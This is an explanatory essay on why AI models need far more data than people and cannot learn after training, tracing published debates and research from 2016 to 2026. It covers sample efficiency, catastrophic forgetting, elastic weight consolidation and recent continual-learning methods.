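Nineteen DeepMind researchers, including Hassabis, answered in November 2017 with *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). They accepted the list of missing ingredients and wrote that a key challenge for their own approach was "the need to find more efficient means of extracting knowledge from potentially limited data".

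Lake and DeepMind's researchers disagreed about where a machine's knowledge should come from. Lake and two co-authors had earlier written a program that could learn a new handwritten character from one example, but they had built in the fact that people write in strokes. DeepMind's researchers doubted that anyone could do this for everything a machine might need to know, including subjects like Japanese cuisine and ice skating, which have no mature science to copy from as physics does. They wanted systems to learn models of such subjects for themselves, with only very general assumptions built in.

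One of DeepMind's systems could also draw new versions of a character after seeing it once, but Lake and colleagues had pointed out that it first needed extensive training on other characters. Botvinick and colleagues replied that the human designer of a hand-built program had also had long training. They added that newer methods had already cut the data that programs like DQN needed.

It is hard to say who was first. DeepMind had posted its character-drawing system in March 2016, a month before the Frostbite comparison appeared, so it was already working on learning from few examples. But it tested the system on characters that Lake had used in 2015. The two groups were reading and answering each other, and by the end of 2017 they agreed that models needed far more data than people and agreed on much of the cause, but still disagreed about how to fix it.

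### Marcus's ten limits

In January 2018, Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, published *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), which lists ten weaknesses of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). The first is that the method is "data hungry". The others include poor transfer to new situations, trouble with hierarchical structure, and confusing correlation with cause.

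Marcus invented the word "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, to show that people can learn a concept from its definition alone. Anyone who reads the definition can immediately say whether they have a schmister. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, and that it worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

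Marcus credited Lake's group with this point and quoted a 2017 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, who then worked at Google. Hinton and his co-authors had warned that the usual networks for recognising images might face "exponential inefficiencies that may lead to their demise". So someone at Google had raised a version of the complaint before Marcus made his list.

Marcus gave a more distinctive explanation for why models need so much data. He argued that neural networks can fill in the gaps between their examples but cannot reach beyond them. He supported this with an experiment from 1997, in which he had trained small networks to copy binary numbers using only even numbers. They could copy even numbers they had never seen, but given 15 they output 14, because the last binary digit of every example had been 0. Marcus treated the need for so much data as a consequence of this deeper problem, since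 a network that is reliable only near its examples needs examples nearly everywhere.

Hinton and another pioneer, Yann LeCun, hoped to reduce the need for human-labelled data by having machines learn from raw material such as video. Marcus thought this useful, but expected the resulting systems to need large amounts of data too. He turned out to be right about language models, which learn from raw text without human labels but still need a great deal of it.

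### May 2020

Two papers that came out in the same month put numbers and a laboratory's name to the complaint about language.

Tal Linzen, then a cognitive scientist at Johns Hopkins University, estimated in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020) that BERT had trained on 3.3 billion words in 2018 and T5, a year later, on about 130 billion. A person encounters fewer than 100 million words before adulthood. Linzen's main complaint was that the public leaderboards for these models ignored how much text each one had used, so a model that learned well from little text had almost no chance of winning. He wanted new leaderboards with fixed training sets, some smaller than 100 million words.

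OpenAI introduced GPT-3 later that month, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The paper's section on limitations lists "poor sample efficiency during pre-training". OpenAI's researchers wrote that GPT-3 was trained on much more text than a person sees in a lifetime, and that its writing starts to lose coherence over long enough passages. OpenAI had therefore published two of the critics' four complaints more than two years before it released ChatGPT.

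OpenAI's GPT-3 paper cites a 2020 source, probably Linzen's essay, for its comparison with people. If so, OpenAI relied on an outsider for the human side of the comparison, but it would already have known that GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of text.

The limitations section is much vaguer about how to fix this. Better sample efficiency "might come from" grounding the model in the physical world or from better algorithms. The researchers suspected that predicting text would run into limits, partly because the training gives every token equal weight, regardless of how much it matters. They suggested learning a better objective from people, adding images, and using reinforcement learning. Laboratories have since done all three, yet the amount of training data has kept growing.

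### How large is the gap?

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this is around 225 billion words, or about 2,250 times a person's 100 million.

The gap in training data between current models and people is even larger. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay of 8 June 2026 from Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel estimates that frontier models are trained on between tens and hundreds of trillions of tokens. The table uses Linzen's estimates for the first three models, and 10 and 100 trillion tokens as two points within Patel's range.

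| Model | Date | Training text | Multiple of 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | October 2018 | 3.3 billion words | 33 |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 28 billion words | 280 |
| T5 | October 2019 | 130 billion words | 1,300 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 300 billion tokens (about 225 billion words) | 2,250 |
| Frontier model, if 10 trillion tokens | June 2026 | About 7.5 trillion words | 75,000 |
| Frontier model, if 100 trillion tokens | June 2026 | About 75 trillion words | 750,000 |

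Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold". His figure for a person is about 200 million tokens, so a model would have to train on 200 trillion tokens for the difference to be a million fold. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens uses 50,000 times as much data as a person.

All of these ratios are rough. The number of tokens per word depends on the language and on the software that splits the text, and computer code doesn't divide into words the same way. Laboratories may also show a model the same text more than once. The human figure varies too. Linzen cites a study that recorded the home of an MIT professor's child and counted about eight million words, heard or spoken, in 15 months, and another estimating that children in poorer Western families hear around 3 million words a year.

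The ratio also measures how much text laboratories use, not how much a model needs to match a person. A frontier model writes in dozens of languages and knows more medicine, law and programming than any one person. Some of the extra text supplies that knowledge, which nobody would expect a child to learn from 100 million words of family conversation.

A common objection to the comparison is that children also learn by seeing, touching and moving. Patel accepts that counting sensory input might raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people born blind or deaf miss much of that input and are no less intelligent, which suggests the extra input does not explain the gap. Linzen thought researchers should settle the matter by experimenting with models that learn from pictures as well as text.

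Others say that evolution did the training in advance. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel answers that the human genome is too small to hold a trained brain. It is about 3 gigabytes, and only 1 or 2 per cent of it codes for proteins, whereas the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution roughly stored a very good way of training a brain, which could fit in the genome.

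### Would a bigger model need less data?

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections against the roughly 5 trillion weights that Patel guesses for a frontier model. So one might hope that size alone would close the gap. Patel argues against this with a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022, which predicts a model's average error per token:

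L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain no matter how large N and D became. A, B, α and β are constants that DeepMind fitted to its experiments. α is about 0.34 and β is about 0.28.

The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed budget, the error is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, which makes the size term about 0.82 times as large as the data term. Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. The size term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value without making the error any worse. The amount of data can then shrink by a factor of

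1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

which Patel rounds to ten. That is very little when the gap is in the thousands or more.

Anyone at DeepMind could have done this calculation in 2022, and perhaps somebody did. It rules out one remedy, but only for models trained in the usual way, because DeepMind fitted the formula to those models.

### Learning in the window

Models learn slowly when training updates their weights, but they can often learn quickly from text in the context window. A current model can pick up a word like "schmister" from its definition alone. The GPT-3 paper already listed defining nonsense words among the tasks that the model most likely learned while reading the prompt. A limitation that Marcus described in January 2018 had therefore begun to weaken by May 2020.

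DeepMind had anticipated something like this. In their 2017 reply, Botvinick and colleagues objected to the claim that neural networks learn only by gradually changing their connections. They listed recent designs that could store new information quickly without such changes. The slow changes could instead teach a network how to learn.

OpenAI said that GPT-3, once trained, had moved closer to human sample efficiency, but that it was unclear whether the model learned new tasks from a few examples or recognised tasks from its training. The company expected the answer to vary by task.

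Experiments with small datasets complicate the question of whether models need far more data than people. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) covers a contest in training language models on about as much text as a child encounters, which is close to what Linzen had asked for. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the pseudonymous writer Gwern sees signs that networks may learn from small data about as well as people do. He cites work from the contest and a test in which models learned to translate an unfamiliar language from one grammar book. He regards the contrast with the trillions of tokens used in ordinary training as a puzzle that nobody has explained.

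Charlie O'Neill, who trains models at the software company Baseten, accepts Patel's million-fold gap but thinks it measures "the wrong loop". In *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, he calls pretraining grotesque, but suggests that the amount of data it uses may not matter much if the resulting model can pick up a new task from a page of instructions.

This need for data matters more when a new skill has to go into the weights. Patel says that each new professional skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample answers and marking schemes, and that the model may then attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times. Reinforcement learning is also inefficient in another way, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. In pretraining, the model has a right answer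 to learn from at every token. In reinforcement learning, it may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives one bit of information, which is whether the final answer was correct.

### Why the laboratories could live with it

OpenAI named the problem in 2020, but the ratio was much worse in 2026. Patel argues that laboratories can profit despite the inefficiency. No employer would train a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before writing one, but a laboratory trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. It can afford to buy more data, and the companies that sell expert examples to the laboratories now earn billions of dollars a year.

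Patel also takes the small gap between competing models as a sign that progress comes mainly from data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, found that freely downloadable models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Patel argues that competitors can copy training data by collecting a public model's answers, but cannot copy training methods that way. If one laboratory had a secret way of learning from far less data, its lead ought to be longer. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because staff who change jobs take methods with them, and competitors may find the same method independently.

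He thinks the laboratories plan to automate AI research first and leave the automated researchers to solve sample efficiency. If he is right, the laboratories know about the limitation and are relying on finding a remedy later. A working remedy from outside would then be very valuable to them.

### An insider who won't say

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist when it released GPT-3, and later left to found the company Safe Superintelligence. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with Patel published on 25 November 2025, he said the most fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

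Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he said that today's models are like the first, but even more so.

He also argued that people probably need less data because they have a better general method of learning, and not just useful knowledge from birth. Evolution may have given people a head start in seeing and moving, because their ancestors depended on both for millions of years. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that, yet people learn them quickly and reliably as well. His argument counts against part of what Lake's group proposed, since they put so much weight on what infants already grasp about objects and other minds.

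When Patel asked what the method was, Sutskever said he had many opinions about it, but that people in the field do not discuss every idea openly and this was one they kept quiet about. So he claims to have at least part of a cause and a remedy, but he did not say whether he withheld them for commercial or safety reasons. He allowed that the answer might be less convenient, because neurons may do more computing than people think.

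His silence makes sense only if he thinks that at least some competitors do not have the idea. He knew OpenAI's research from the inside until he left, so his belief is weak evidence against the view that somebody in a laboratory has already thought of everything. He told Patel that the rush to build ever larger models had led everyone to do the same thing, and that there were now more companies than ideas. But the founder of a company with a secret method has a strong motive to say this, and his idea may be wrong.

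As of September 2026, people who train models still named generalization as something that could hold AI back. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three of them for the most likely technical reason the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, said that models might become excellent at whatever people put into a test or a training environment without "the true spark of generalization". He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalization. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed that this could happen, and said that models are held back by their weak spots, such as poor judgment and difficulty checking their own work. O'Neill, the third guest, said it depended on how far the current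 recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

None of them works at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and Patel chose them partly because they were free to talk. Their answers are good evidence that well-informed researchers consider the cause unsettled, but weaker evidence about what the largest laboratories have found in private.

### Gwern's dated proposal

Gwern's essay is unusual because it is by an outsider and gives a specific cause, a specific remedy and a date. The page lists its creation date as 21 April 2024. Its source code contains a short summary of the idea, with the same date, and the command for making a cryptographic hash of the summary, so that readers could later check the wording. The hash proves the date only if it appeared on or near that day somewhere Gwern could not alter it afterwards.

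The proposal concerns the step size η in the training formula w ← w − η∇L(w). One can picture the error as a landscape and the weights as a ball rolling downhill. With small steps, the ball settles in the first valley it reaches. According to Gwern, language models do something like this and end up memorising enormous amounts of text while still making stupid mistakes. With very large steps, the ball keeps flying out of narrow valleys and can come to rest only in a broad one, where the network has learned a general rule. He calls this "catapulting".

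Gwern suggests that human brains learn in the second way: they have far more connections than they need, take huge learning steps, and learn from a small and varied set of experiences. Such a learner would perform badly for a long time and forget most of what it experienced, but generalise well in the end. He thinks this could explain why children say such odd things and why adults remember almost nothing of early childhood.

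He first argues that the usual explanations fail. Children do not seem to choose their experiences very cleverly, since they watch the same video hundreds of times. Training on robot data had not made models better at other tasks. And nobody had found a learning rule in the brain that works better than the one engineers already use.

To test the idea, Gwern proposes training a model with several trillion weights for relatively few steps, with a step size that repeatedly rises and falls, and then trying it on arithmetic and on images designed to fool it. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, he rates the idea "unlikely" to be true.

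Much of the research behind Gwern's claim came from laboratories. OpenAI researchers had described "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its examples, and had published work on networks that improve again after becoming larger than they seem to need to be. A laboratory could therefore have reached the same conclusion independently. To match Gwern's claim, it would have to report that very large steps and a very large model together reduce the need for data, so a paper on grokking alone would not be enough.

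His test also needs a model so large that hardly anyone outside a big company could afford to train it. Outsiders can read about the idea on Gwern's page, but people at the frontier laboratories are best placed to find out whether it works.

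## Did the laboratories know that models do not learn after training?

Of the critics' four complaints, the lack of learning after training is the one laboratories can most easily say they already knew about. Psychologists described the main obstacle in 1989, and by the end of 2016 DeepMind had explained how it arises and published a partial remedy. More than eight years later, an essay by Dwarkesh Patel made this limitation a popular explanation for slow progress in AI.

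### Why new lessons damage old ones

An obvious way to keep a model learning is to continue training it after release. Every night the company could collect the day's corrections and apply the usual formula, w ← w − η∇L(w), to them. But L(w) would then measure only the error on those corrections. If a change to the weights reduced that error but made the model worse at French, the training program would still make the change, because L(w) doesn't measure the model's French.

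A program with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose a shop uses one to sort its email, and it gives each message a score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

x₁ is 1 if the message contains the word "refund" and 0 if it does not, and x₂ does the same for the word "thanks". Messages that score near 1 go to the complaints desk. The shop first trains the program on messages that contain only "refund", which should score 1. Call this task A. Starting from zero, the weights end up at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

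Then the shop notices that the program is also sending people who write "thanks for the refund" to the complaints desk. For task B, the shop trains the program on these messages alone, with a target score of 0. At first they score 1 + 0 = 1. The squared error is (w₁ + w₂)², and its slope is 2 for both weights. With a step size of 0.1, the first step lowers each weight by 0.2, to 0.8 and −0.2. The thank-you messages now score 0.6, which is closer to the target, but the score for a message with only "refund" has fallen from 1 to 0.8. Training continues until the weights reach 0.5 and −0.5. The thank-you messages then score exactly 0, but a message demanding a refund scores only 0.5.

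The damage was avoidable, since weights of 1 and −1 get both tasks exactly right. Training on task B lowered both weights equally, although task A depended on only one of them. If the shop had mixed the two kinds of message, training would have found 1 and −1. Laboratories mix their examples this way when they shuffle all their text for the main training. Mixing is harder afterwards, because the laboratory has to keep the old examples and train on them again with every new batch.

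### DeepMind's springs

Two psychologists, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, described the problem in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). A connectionist network is what people now call a neural network. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, December 2016) cited their paper among the early descriptions. Hassabis was one of the 2016 paper's authors, and all but one of them worked only at DeepMind. They called the lack of algorithms for continual learning "a key barrier to the development of artificial general intelligence".

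They explained forgetting in the same way as the email example does: the weights that matter for task A change to suit task B. Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

L(w) = L_B(w) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − aᵢ)²

L_B is the error on the new task, B, and aᵢ is the value that weight i had at the end of training on the old task, A. λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. Fᵢ comes from Fisher information and estimates how quickly the error on task A would rise if weight i moved. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that mattered more to task A. The penalty protects old skills without the old examples, but it requires the saved old weights and their F values.

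In the shop's program, F is positive for w₁ and zero for w₂, because task A never used w₂. The penalty holds w₁ at 1 and lets w₂ fall to −1. The table compares this with the alternatives, including an equally strong penalty on both weights, (w₁ − 1)² + w₂².

| How the program learns task B | w₁ | w₂ | "Refund" alone (should be 1) | Both words (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
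| Task B alone | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both tasks mixed | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Task B with equal springs | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Task B with EWC | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

DeepMind found the same pattern in real networks. In one experiment, each task was to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been scrambled in a different fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Restricting changes to all weights equally preserved the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned a long sequence of these tasks with only a modest rise in errors.

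Kirkpatrick and colleagues then trained DQN, the Atari program, on ten games in turn. They capped the score for each game at 1, which represented human level, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, because the program never played more than one game at a time. With EWC it learned several, with help from a few weights reserved for each game, a separate store of recent play for each game, and a component that identified the current game.

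In 2016, DeepMind took the idea from neuroscience research on the cortex. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its neurons grow and stay enlarged for months, and if researchers erase those connections, the mouse loses the skill.

By then DeepMind had stated the limitation, measured it, assigned people to work on it and, for small networks, explained it. It had not shown a remedy for anything like a language model. The evidence for EWC still comes largely from small problems. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again used handwritten digits and found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting while slightly slowing the learning of new tasks. A chatbot's users do not sort their requests into separate, labelled tasks, and it is hard to say which weights matter to a model that people use for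 almost everything.

### A line in the GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) stated that GPT-4, like earlier GPT models, "does not learn from experience". It listed this limitation alongside the model's tendency to make things up and its limited context window.

The GPT-4 Technical Report states that the model does not learn from experience, but gives no cause or remedy. OpenAI also declined to describe the model's size, training data or training method, citing competition and safety, so the report doesn't show whether anyone at the company was working on the problem. It is still good evidence that OpenAI knew of the limitation by 2023, two years before an outsider who announced it in 2025.

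### Patel's "huge huge problem"

On 2 June 2025 Patel wrote in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay on his site Dwarkesh Podcast, that the "lack of continual learning is a huge huge problem." He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast by tidying transcripts, picking out clips and drafting essays with him, and he rated them five out of ten.

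Patel compared teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone without letting any student practise. One student tries once and gets it wrong. The teacher sends her away, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to the next student, who has to play Charlie Parker from them. Patel thought users could teach a model only in this way. Midway through a session, a model would pick up his taste and start making good suggestions, but by the next session it had lost all of it.

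The laboratories had already published both the symptom and its cause. Patel added a claim about how much the limitation matters. He argued that large companies were failing to use the models because a model that never improves on the job is not very useful, not because their managers were stodgy. He expected that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does.

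At least one person inside a laboratory had said something close to the opposite about how important this limitation is. In a podcast before the essay, Trenton Bricken of Anthropic told Patel that white-collar jobs should be automated within five years even if progress stalled completely, because data on them was easy enough to collect. Bricken surely knew that the weights of Anthropic's models stay fixed in use, but he didn't think it would matter so much.

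Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, agreed with much of Patel's essay, and he too doubted that AI would automate most white-collar work without further progress. But he commented on Dwarkesh Podcast that on most useful tasks, other limits hold models back before their inability to learn on the job does. Models trying to write software on their own did worse than a human given three hours, and he attributed this to their being poor agents or confused. He also thought that a little ordinary extra training would fix the problem with Patel's transcripts, but that nobody had yet turned such training into an easy-to-use product. These are reasonable points, and Patel's evidence was mostly his own experience with one small business.

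Laboratory staff said more about the subject in the months after the essay. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had "some evidence" that continual learning was not as difficult as it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Sutskever, by then at his own company, agreed with Patel on Patel's podcast in November. Hassabis, who had included long-term memory in his earlier list of gaps, was using the term "continual learning" by January 2026.

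The order of events does not prove that Patel influenced the laboratories. Hassabis co-wrote a paper on continual learning in 2016, and Google DeepMind was advertising for people to work on it in May 2024. Google Research, another part of Google, first published a design called Titans in December 2024. It has a small memory module that changes its own weights whenever the incoming text is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Google's researchers presented a version of the company's best-known later work on the problem at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. NeurIPS takes submissions in May, so they had presumably written a first draft before Patel's essay appeared on 2 June.

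Patel may still have changed what people at the laboratories talked about, or how urgent they thought the problem was. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that if a learner like a human were close, the laboratories' present method of training skills into models one after another would have no future. On that reading, the training programmes suggest that the laboratories did not expect to fix the problem soon, despite what Amodei and Douglas said, though the laboratories could also have been hedging.

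### Notes in place of new weights

Saved notes are the most common substitute for learning. Transformer compares Anthropic's Claude, which looks up stored facts about a user, to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself.

When a long session outgrows the context window, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has the model summarize the session so far and continue from that summary. Patel found that the model would then often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work even worse outside programming, where less of what a worker knows is already in text.

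Another approach is to make the window larger, so that less has to be left out. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about two million tokens, or roughly 25 novels. But every token in the window uses memory and computing time, and models often use very long texts less well than short ones.

Notes cannot cause catastrophic forgetting, because they leave the weights unchanged, but they can cause a milder version of the same problem. For example, adding a seventh rule to a list of instructions can make a model start ignoring the third. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes companies that turn each failure of an AI agent into a corrected instruction, a revised memory or new training data. The hard part is making sure that the fix for one case does not break another unnoticed, and some of the companies now test for this before every update.

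### Google's fast and slow weights

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), which Google researchers took to NeurIPS, starts from the same comparison as *Memento*. It likens a language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers life before the illness but can't form new long-term memories. The paper traces the problem to the design of the transformer, which has no part that updates at a rate between two extremes. Attention takes account of each new token immediately, while the feedforward blocks, which store much of what the model learned in training, never change in use.

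The Hope design fills the gap with a chain of feedforward blocks that update at different rates. The fast blocks adapt quickly but also forget quickly, while the slow blocks retain what they have stored. If a fast block loses something, it may be able to recover part of it from a slower one. Hope also includes a module that learns how to modify itself.

Behrouz and colleagues first fitted the chain of blocks to two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights, and trained them on a further 15 billion tokens. The models then had to sort short texts, such as customers' banking queries, into categories that arrived a few at a time. The modified models were more accurate than ordinary models given the examples in their context windows, and they also beat EWC.

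A second test was closer to what people mean by learning on the job. The models had to learn to translate from two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model managed each language separately but did far worse when it learned them in sequence. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory learned them in sequence and nearly matched the ordinary model's scores with one language at a time.

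Hope did less well at retrieving facts from a long text. Google's researchers trained small models from scratch, hid several labelled facts in a 16,000-token text, and asked the models for one of them. An ordinary transformer scored 61.4 per cent and Hope 14.8. A variant of Hope that kept the transformer's attention scored 60.8, so slow and fast weights seem able to add to attention but not replace it.

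Behrouz and colleagues do not claim to have solved forgetting. When an investor asked Behrouz whether the design might be enough for continual learning, he said it might, "but I doubt that". Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was already around and that Google's researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He thought a real solution would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out for itself what problem it was facing, and people still do both for Hope. Size is another reason for caution, because the versions of Hope that Google trained from scratch had at most 1.3 billion weights, while outsiders guess that Google's Gemini 3 Pro has about a trillion.

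### Turning a document into weights

Some researchers want to keep the convenience of notes but store them in the model's weights. The basic method is context distillation, which could, for example, train an agent's notes on a booking system into its weights. Researchers at Anthropic used it in 2021 to train a standing set of instructions into a model. The method is slow because every new document needs its own round of training.

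Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, found a way to do most of that training in advance. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, built a second network that reads a document once and produces the weight changes directly. They trained it to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over a large collection of documents and questions:

KL( p_w(y | x, c) ‖ p_{w+H(c)}(y | x) )

Here c is a document, x a question and y an answer. H(c) is the weight change that the second network produces from the document. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. The left-hand side is the model with the document in its context window, and the right-hand side is the altered model without it.

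The changes take a compact form called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). To change a large grid of weights W, the network supplies two thin grids, A and B, and the model uses W + αBA, where α is a scaling factor. Changing every weight in a 2,304 by 9,216 grid directly would take about 21 million numbers. With thin grids eight numbers wide, the change takes about 92,000.

On a standard reading test, a model with about two billion weights reached 82.5 per cent of the score it got with the passage in its window. Storing a passage took less than a second, while ordinary context distillation took more than 100 seconds. In a separate, simpler test, the second network had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens but could still store a number hidden in a text of 40,000 tokens, about five times what the model's window could hold.

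On two sets of questions about long documents, though, the model scored only about half as well as usual. Storing text in the weights also caused a new form of interference. Charakorn and colleagues stored a single irrelevant sentence, "You are a useful assistant", in the model's weights and then gave it the reading questions without the passages. It scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 when the sentence was in the context window instead. They suspect that the second network had learned to treat every question as being about the text it had just stored. They suggest training it on irrelevant questions too, and leave the steady accumulation of knowledge over time to later work.

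*Internalizer* (2026) reports a similar system for a much larger model, the 284-billion-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash. After storing an unfamiliar document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model could predict the next token correctly 84.9 per cent of the time without seeing the document, about 22 percentage points better than before. The test supplied the correct text up to that point at every step, so the task was easier than reciting the document from memory, and further still from learning a skill. The researchers call the result a basis to build on, and had not yet established whether it helps with real tasks.

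Other experiments change the weights while the model is working. S&P Global (2026) singled out TTT-E2E as a possible route to continual learning with long texts. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other American universities reported that a freely downloadable 27-billion-weight model had edited some of its own weights without any training program. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. In five of eight reported sessions, the model tried an edit and then withdrew it. Every session started from the original weights, so the improvements did not build on each other as a person's do.

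OpenAI had a small part in a related result. Earlier that month, researchers at MIT had described how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. This shows that a frontier model can improve another model by editing its weights directly, but not that Astra learned anything from its own work.

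None of these is a product in which a customer's corrections permanently change the model. A company might hesitate to sell one even if it knew how to build it. Transformer points out that malicious users could teach such a model to be racist, and that well-meaning users could weaken its original training. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos that safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that kept learning after it was tested. The frozen weights of released models are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the laboratories were unaware of this limitation.

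### Would better memory be enough?

Researchers who agree that models do not learn after training disagree about what is missing. Amodei has suggested that longer context windows might be sufficient, and OpenAI's recruiters have made a similar bet. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, calls continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that clever people cannot resist, whether or not it is worth solving. He expects larger systems to become indistinguishable from human learners without any special method. Greenblatt is somewhere in the middle. He thinks a model could learn as people do, by noticing what went well and adjusting its weights, if it were better at judging its own work and learned more from each attempt. He sees both as differences of degree between models and people, and thinks they are already shrinking.

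Byrnes thinks this is a difference in kind. He compares language models with two of DeepMind's game-playing programs, DQN and AlphaZero. Each program has a rule for choosing its next move and another for changing its weights afterwards. Each starts from random weights, has no expert to copy, and gets better the longer it runs. Byrnes puts the human brain in the same broad class as these programs.

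Byrnes next imagines training a transformer to imitate DQN as it learns the game Breakout over a million rounds, going from beginner to expert, then freezing the transformer's weights and having it play. It might copy the beginner or the expert quite well. To copy the learning, however, it would have to work out what a million changes to DQN's weights would have produced, without changing its own. An ideal learner that could consider every possible program would discover DQN's updating rule and run it. A real transformer can only discover what its own fixed calculation can express, and Byrnes does not believe that this calculation can contain a whole different learning program.

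Byrnes makes the same point about people. A language model can imitate someone who knows a subject because it has read a great deal of such people's writing. But it can't imitate the twenty years of learning that turn a teenager into a leading expert, and no set of notes would let the teenager skip those years. Byrnes distinguishes the information in notes from the knowledge built over those years, which includes new ways of thinking that later learning depends on.

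Byrnes's argument covers only models with frozen weights that learned by imitation. He accepts that engineers might add a program that keeps updating the weights after release, and he takes no position on whether this would work. He says only that the learning would then come from the added program, not from the imitation. Nested Learning and Doc-to-LoRA are attempts at something similar, so they don't refute him, although he doubts that fast document storage counts as real learning in his sense.

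He also accepts that a model can imitate a few steps of weight-changing inside its context window. By 2022, researchers at DeepMind, led by Michael Laskin, had tested how far this goes. They trained a transformer on the complete learning histories of other programs. With its weights frozen, the transformer then got better at new tasks of the same kind as it practised them. Byrnes is reluctant to take the result at face value. Even if the result is right, the tasks were small, and improving at them is far from building a new science. Still, DeepMind had run an experiment on one of Byrnes's central claims and had drawn the opposite conclusion.

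The argument matters less to Mowshowitz, who thinks language models would transform the world even if they stayed at about their current level and never acquired continual learning. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* he is also less sceptical than Patel about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz and Patel could both be right about the economy even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm.

### Sutton and Javed's cure

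Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta, dislikes the phrase "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. They reason that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so anything an agent learns is an approximation that needs constant updating. A model that stops learning will go out of date however much data it was trained on.

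*Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, reports Sutton's view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind the method continual backprop. If he is right, he and Javed, who work outside the frontier laboratories, have the remedy that Google DeepMind was still hiring people to look for in June 2026.

Sutton and his colleagues at Alberta published the method in *Nature* in 2024. During training, the program regularly resets a small number of the network's least useful units to random values. In their experiments, ordinary networks that trained on one task after another gradually lost the ability to learn anything new, while networks with the resets kept it.

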